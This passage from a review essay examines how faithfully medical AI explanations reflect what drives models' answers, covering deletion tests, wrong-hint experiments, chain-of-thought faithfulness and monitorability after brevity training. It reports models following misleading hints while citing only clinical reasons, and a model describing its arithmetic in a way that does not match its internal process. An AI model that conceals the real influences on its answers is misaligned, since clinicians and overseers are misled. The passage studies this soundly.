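Known causes are usually strong predictors, so a model that learns only associations will also find many of them. Suppose a method that recovers causes would rank smoking highly for lung cancer 95% of the time, and a method that finds only associations would do so 90% of the time. Seeing smoking ranked highly then raises the odds that the method recovers causes by only about 6%.

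The most influential source in the nodule study was chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Lasko and colleagues cite evidence that COPD raises the risk of lung cancer independently of smoking. But smoking causes both diseases, so COPD would also rank highly in a model that used it only as a sign of smoking. Agreement between models doesn't show that a highly ranked factor is a cause either. *Association of NT-proBNP/LVEF with angiographic coronary disease burden in acute myocardial infarction* reports a correlation of 0.978 between the SHAP rankings of two models, but warns against treating such importance as evidence of causality.

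Inputs whose association with the outcome differs from their causal effect make a better test. Asthma is one in the pneumonia data, since a method that recovers causes should not show asthma as protecting patients. Record length was another. It predicted cancer without causing it, and the nodule model failed on it. A developer could list such inputs in advance and report how many an ordinary prediction model gets wrong on the same data.

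Even a method that passed this test could be wrong about causes nobody has established. Known causes tend to be common, strong and well recorded, which makes them easier to learn. Unrecorded factors can also distort the explanation of one input but not another, so a correct answer about smoking is little evidence that the method is right about other inputs. In the nodule model, a recent birth without complications slightly raised the predicted risk of cancer, and Lasko and colleagues found no published estimate of the true risk in such patients. The pattern could be a discovery, or it could arise because doctors avoid scanning new mothers unless they suspect something serious.

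## Testing the reasons that language models give for medical answers

Heat maps and SHAP scores come from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. A language model can write its own explanation, one word at a time, just as it writes its answer. If it writes its reasoning before the answer, as a chain of thought, the reasoning can influence the answer because the model produces the answer from the text so far. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but they may still correctly describe what did.

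The reasons a model gives can also differ from the process that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers examined the internal workings of an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined memorised approximate sums with some calculation. When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also classified 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answers.

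Researchers have tested the reasons a language model gives for its medical answers mainly by deleting a fact the model cited, inserting a misleading hint, and checking whether the reasons predict the model's answer for a similar patient.

### Deleting the facts that a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their deletion test has four steps:

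1. The model answers a question and lists up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question.
2. The tester blacks out one of the quotations in the question.
3. The model answers the altered question from scratch.
4. The step counts as causal if the answer changes.

Between 10% and 12% of reasoning steps passed the test. The test alters the question and leaves the reasoning unchanged, although Afolabi and colleagues describe it as removing steps from the reasoning. It is a removal test on the facts that the model quoted, so it can't show whether writing the reasoning affected the answer.

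In their own example, blacking out a phrase did not remove the fact from the question. A six-month-old boy has silver hair and repeated infections, and the right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The tester blacked out the words the model had quoted, "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned the boy's hospital stays for bacterial infections. As with creatinine and urea in the kidney alarm, an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the fact.

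Afolabi and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the direction of the changes. They compared the damage rate, which is the share of deletions that turned a right answer wrong, with the rescue rate, which is the share that turned a wrong answer right. The rescue rate was higher for all three models. They concluded that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, and took this as a sign that the stated reasons were often not the real ones.

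However, the two rates have different denominators, because the damage rate covers only questions the model first answered correctly and the rescue rate covers only those it first got wrong. The last two columns of the table put both rates on the same scale, the average effect of one deletion per 100 questions.

| Model | Right before deletion | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
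|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 5% | 31% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 of 100 | 11% | 14% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 of 100 | 9% | 22% | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Deletions therefore did more harm than good for every model, and accuracy fell to 90%, 78% and 84%. The rescue rate for ChatGPT-5 is based on eight questions. For the other two models, the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Some rescues would probably have happened without any deletion, because models are often uncertain about questions they get wrong and may answer differently the next time. Afolabi and colleagues call the result likely evidence of unfaithfulness rather than proof, partly because the black marks themselves could have affected the models' answers.

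### Why right answers change less often

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on 150 MedQA questions with six models, including MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine. Each model answered a question and named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The figure was 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong.

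Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox. They suggest that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify those answers in plausible medical language. But a model that used every concept it named could produce the same pattern.

Suppose a model gives each diagnosis points and picks the one with the most. In an easy case, five findings each add 2 points to the right diagnosis, for a total of 10, and the nearest rival has 5. Removing any one finding leaves 8 points and the same answer, so by this test none of the five is causal. In a borderline case, three findings each add 2 points to a diagnosis, for a total of 6, and the rival again has 5. Removing any one finding leaves 4 points and changes the answer, so by this test all three are causal, even though the model used every finding in the same way in both cases.

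Models are right more often in easy cases, so this could explain the paradox even if the models use no shortcuts. Two other results fit this explanation. Removals changed the answer more often on questions that many of the models got wrong, and on questions where a model's answers varied when it was asked repeatedly. Bolla and colleagues read the second result as a warning that a consistent model may be using a stable shortcut. That is possible, but a model with several good reasons for its answer would also be consistent.

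An unsure model can also change its answer after an edit that removes nothing. Bolla and colleagues collected the data needed to check for this, though they used them for other purposes. They asked every question ten times and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question three times while keeping the clinical details.

| Model | Different answer when asked again | Different answer after rephrasing | Different answer after removing a cited concept |
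|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rephrasing the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. For the other three models, removal changed the answer more often than rephrasing did, by 9 to 19 percentage points, which is better evidence that their cited concepts mattered. The comparison is rough, because rephrasing alters the whole question and can lose details. In the paper's example, one rephrased version seems to have replaced a newborn's small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features", and the model's answer changed.

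The same example shows how hard it can be to decide what to remove. The newborn also had a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone. One of its five concepts was DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder it had inferred from the findings. The researchers count this concept as causal, even though the question doesn't mention it and they had nothing to delete. They count the abnormal facial features as unused because the answer stayed the same without them. But the model could have used both the facial features and the heart defect, since the heart defect alone may have been enough to suggest DiGeorge syndrome.

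Bolla and colleagues also warn against trusting an answer because two models agree on it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8% (measured as intersection over union). This low overlap is weak evidence that the models reasoned differently, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% when it was asked the same question again. The measure may count two names for one finding as two concepts.

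### Deleting text that the model did not cite

These studies lack a comparison with uncited text. A tester could delete a passage of similar length that the model did not mention, and report

(share of answers that change after deleting cited text) − (share that change after deleting uncited text).

If the shares were 23% and 15%, only 8 percentage points would reflect the special importance of the cited facts. A difference near zero could mean that the cited facts mattered little, or that the uncited ones mattered just as much and the explanation left out something important. Asking the unaltered question again would show which changes were due to chance.

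When clues are redundant, the tester should delete every mention of a fact, and should also delete several cited facts together. Afolabi and colleagues recommend that future work use multi-step deletions and neutral placeholders. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a review by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026, revised in October), found only one clinical study that tested stated reasons by deletion.

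### Wrong hints

Adding a hint to a question, like planting a signal in a scan, lets the experimenter know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming one option as correct to each of their 100 questions, and asked the models for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Followed the hint | Mentioned the hint |
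|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. A program identified mentions by searching the explanations for phrases such as "the hint suggests", so it may have missed subtler ones. Developers also train these models, in part, to follow explicit hints. The test is still relevant to medicine because a referral letter can contain a wrong diagnosis.

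Hint tests can stop working as models improve. In a 2023 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the worked examples before each question always had the right answer in the same position. This hint lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned it. When Afolabi and colleagues used the same hint, their models wrongly chose the answer in that position only 1% or 2% of the time. If a hint doesn't influence a model's answers, the test can't show whether the model's explanations leave out real influences.

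### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasons unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasons that omit a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer. The hint may also have affected the answer by steering the reasoning towards arguments for the hinted option.

They tested this on general reasoning questions, mostly with small open models. They selected chains of thought that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then replaced each whole chain with three dots and had the model answer again. If the model had not relied on the chain, its answer should have stayed the same. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. This test removes the reasoning itself, unlike the deletions of Afolabi and colleagues.

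A second experiment separated two routes from the hint to the answer. Write p(question, reasoning) for the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no hint in the question or the reasoning, 30% when only the question contains the hint, and 35% when the model gets the question without the hint but with the hinted reasoning. The direct effect is 20 points (30 minus 10) and the indirect effect is 25 points (35 minus 10). When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore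 carried some of the hint's influence without naming the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models 16 attempts at each question. One small model mentioned the professor at least once for close to 90% of questions, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped these models when the hint was a piece of computer code or a mark beside an option. Repeated attempts are also of limited use to a doctor, who normally sees a single explanation. The language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

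Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They require a chain of thought to disclose all the critical causes of the answer, though not every internal computation. A hint that reverses the answer is surely a critical cause.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an unmentioned hint doesn't prove the written reasoning was irrelevant. But suppose a model recommends the wrong drug because a referral letter named it, and gives only clinical arguments. Those arguments may have helped produce the answer, but the doctor wouldn't learn that the letter had prompted them, so the incomplete reasons would mislead the doctor as much as invented ones.

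The length of a model's reasoning may affect how much it discloses about what influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models to reason in fewer words. They then added a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong option, to 150 MedQA questions. Another language model judged from the reasoning alone whether the sentence had influenced the answer. Among Qwen3-8B's answers that matched the misleading sentence, it judged that the sentence had no influence in 6% of cases before the training and in 40% after the strictest version.

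In one question, a 15-year-old developed rigid muscles and a fever after surgery, and the right answer was the drug dantrolene. The added sentence said that colleagues favoured cyproheptadine, and Qwen3-8B chose it both before and after training. Before training, the model gave the colleagues' opinion as its reason. Afterwards, it gave only clinical reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, more often still mentioned the opinion after training, but described it as agreeing with the model's own conclusion. A keyword search could count that as honest disclosure.

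### Predicting the answer for a similar patient

Another approach treats an explanation as faithful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on seven datasets, three of them clinical: heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The test works as follows:

1. The model reads a patient's description, answers yes or no, and explains its answer.
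2. The tester finds another patient in the dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the answer, and predicts what the first model will answer for the other patient.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

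(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 72.5% to 82.05%, a score of 35% (0.0955/0.275). The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, and the average on the diabetes data was 43%. The test compares predictions with the model's own answers, not the true diagnosis, so a model that diagnoses poorly can score well if its explanations accurately reflect how it answers. Because the second patient comes from real data, the test also avoids the impossible records that removal tests can create. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human predictors as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

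Most of the improvement came from having any sensible account of why someone might give the model's answer, and had little to do with the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. These replacements produced 88% to 95% of the improvement that the model's own explanations did. The remaining advantage of the model's own explanations, 1.7 to 4.3 points on the score, was statistically significant for every family of models. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take this advantage as evidence that models have some access to their own decision process.

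The explanations also made the predictors less likely to expect a change when the model gave both patients the same answer. The predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of these cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, who used the same seven datasets, separately examined pairs of patients for whom the answer did change. On those pairs, their models' reasoning before the extra training made predictions 2 to 3 points less accurate. The overall improvement therefore came from pairs for whom the answer stayed the same.

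This matters to a doctor who wants to know which finding would change the advice. In one pair of cases, two women had the same slightly raised glucose level and differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The model answered no for the woman at low risk, and its reasoning discounted genetic risk and described glucose as the main factor. For the woman at medium risk, the model answered yes. Three predictors had all expected this answer without the reasoning, but expected a no after reading it.

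Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models they report, and in 7.7% for GPT-5.2. On the breast cancer data, highly misleading explanations were 83% more likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy. Differences in tumour grade, the feature that most influenced the answers, did not make them more likely.

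A low score doesn't always mean that the reasons are bad, because nobody can reliably predict a model that answers at random. Before the extra training, one of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' models answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest. Its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor, and its score on the diabetes data was 77%. After the model was trained to reason more briefly, it gave much the same explanation, still naming glucose, but its answers became erratic and followed glucose less strictly. The score fell to 12%.

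The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Among the commercial models, size had no clear effect on the score. More reasoning made a small difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5.2. A hospital therefore can't assume that a more capable model gives more faithful explanations, and would have to run the test on the version it uses.

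### Written reasons for a chest X-ray classifier

An image classifier can't write, so a separate text generator has to explain its diagnoses. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that such a generator's text need not reflect the classifier. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) describes a system meant to tie the text to the classifier. The system writes a sentence for each diagnosis the classifier makes, turns the sentence into an artificial image, and feeds that image back to the classifier. Training rewards sentences whose images produce the same diagnosis and similar internal activity in the classifier as the original image. The system learns its writing style from only five clinician-written sentences per diagnosis.

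Rio-Torto and colleagues score the sentences against the classifier's own output. The classifier predicts both diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and evidence, such as an opacity in the lung. If the radiologist's report mentions an opacity that the classifier did not detect, a faithful sentence should leave it out. A program extracts the evidence from each sentence and compares it with the classifier's predictions to compute an F1 score, averaged so that rare kinds of evidence count as much as common ones.

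The system scored 9.4 out of 100 when explaining a finished classifier and 10.6 when the researchers trained the classifier along with it. An earlier system that learned from a clinician's sentence for every example scored 10.4. These scores are low for a system that receives the predicted evidence as input. Even a perfect score would show only that the sentence repeated the classifier's other predictions. For example, the classifier could detect an opacity in one part of the film and diagnose pneumonia from another.

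In another of the paper's tests, a second model names the diagnosis from the sentence alone. The second model agreed with the classifier about 90% of the time, but such sentences often state the diagnosis, so the test may measure little more than the second model's ability to read. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about a different patient.

Rio-Torto and colleagues also ran a removal test, in which the second model found the area of the film that a sentence described and covered it. The classifier then changed its decision in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on the version of the system. The rate was highest for the earlier system, whose sentences Rio-Torto and colleagues consider plausible but unfaithful. Covering a random area of the same size would show how many of these changes came from the covering itself.
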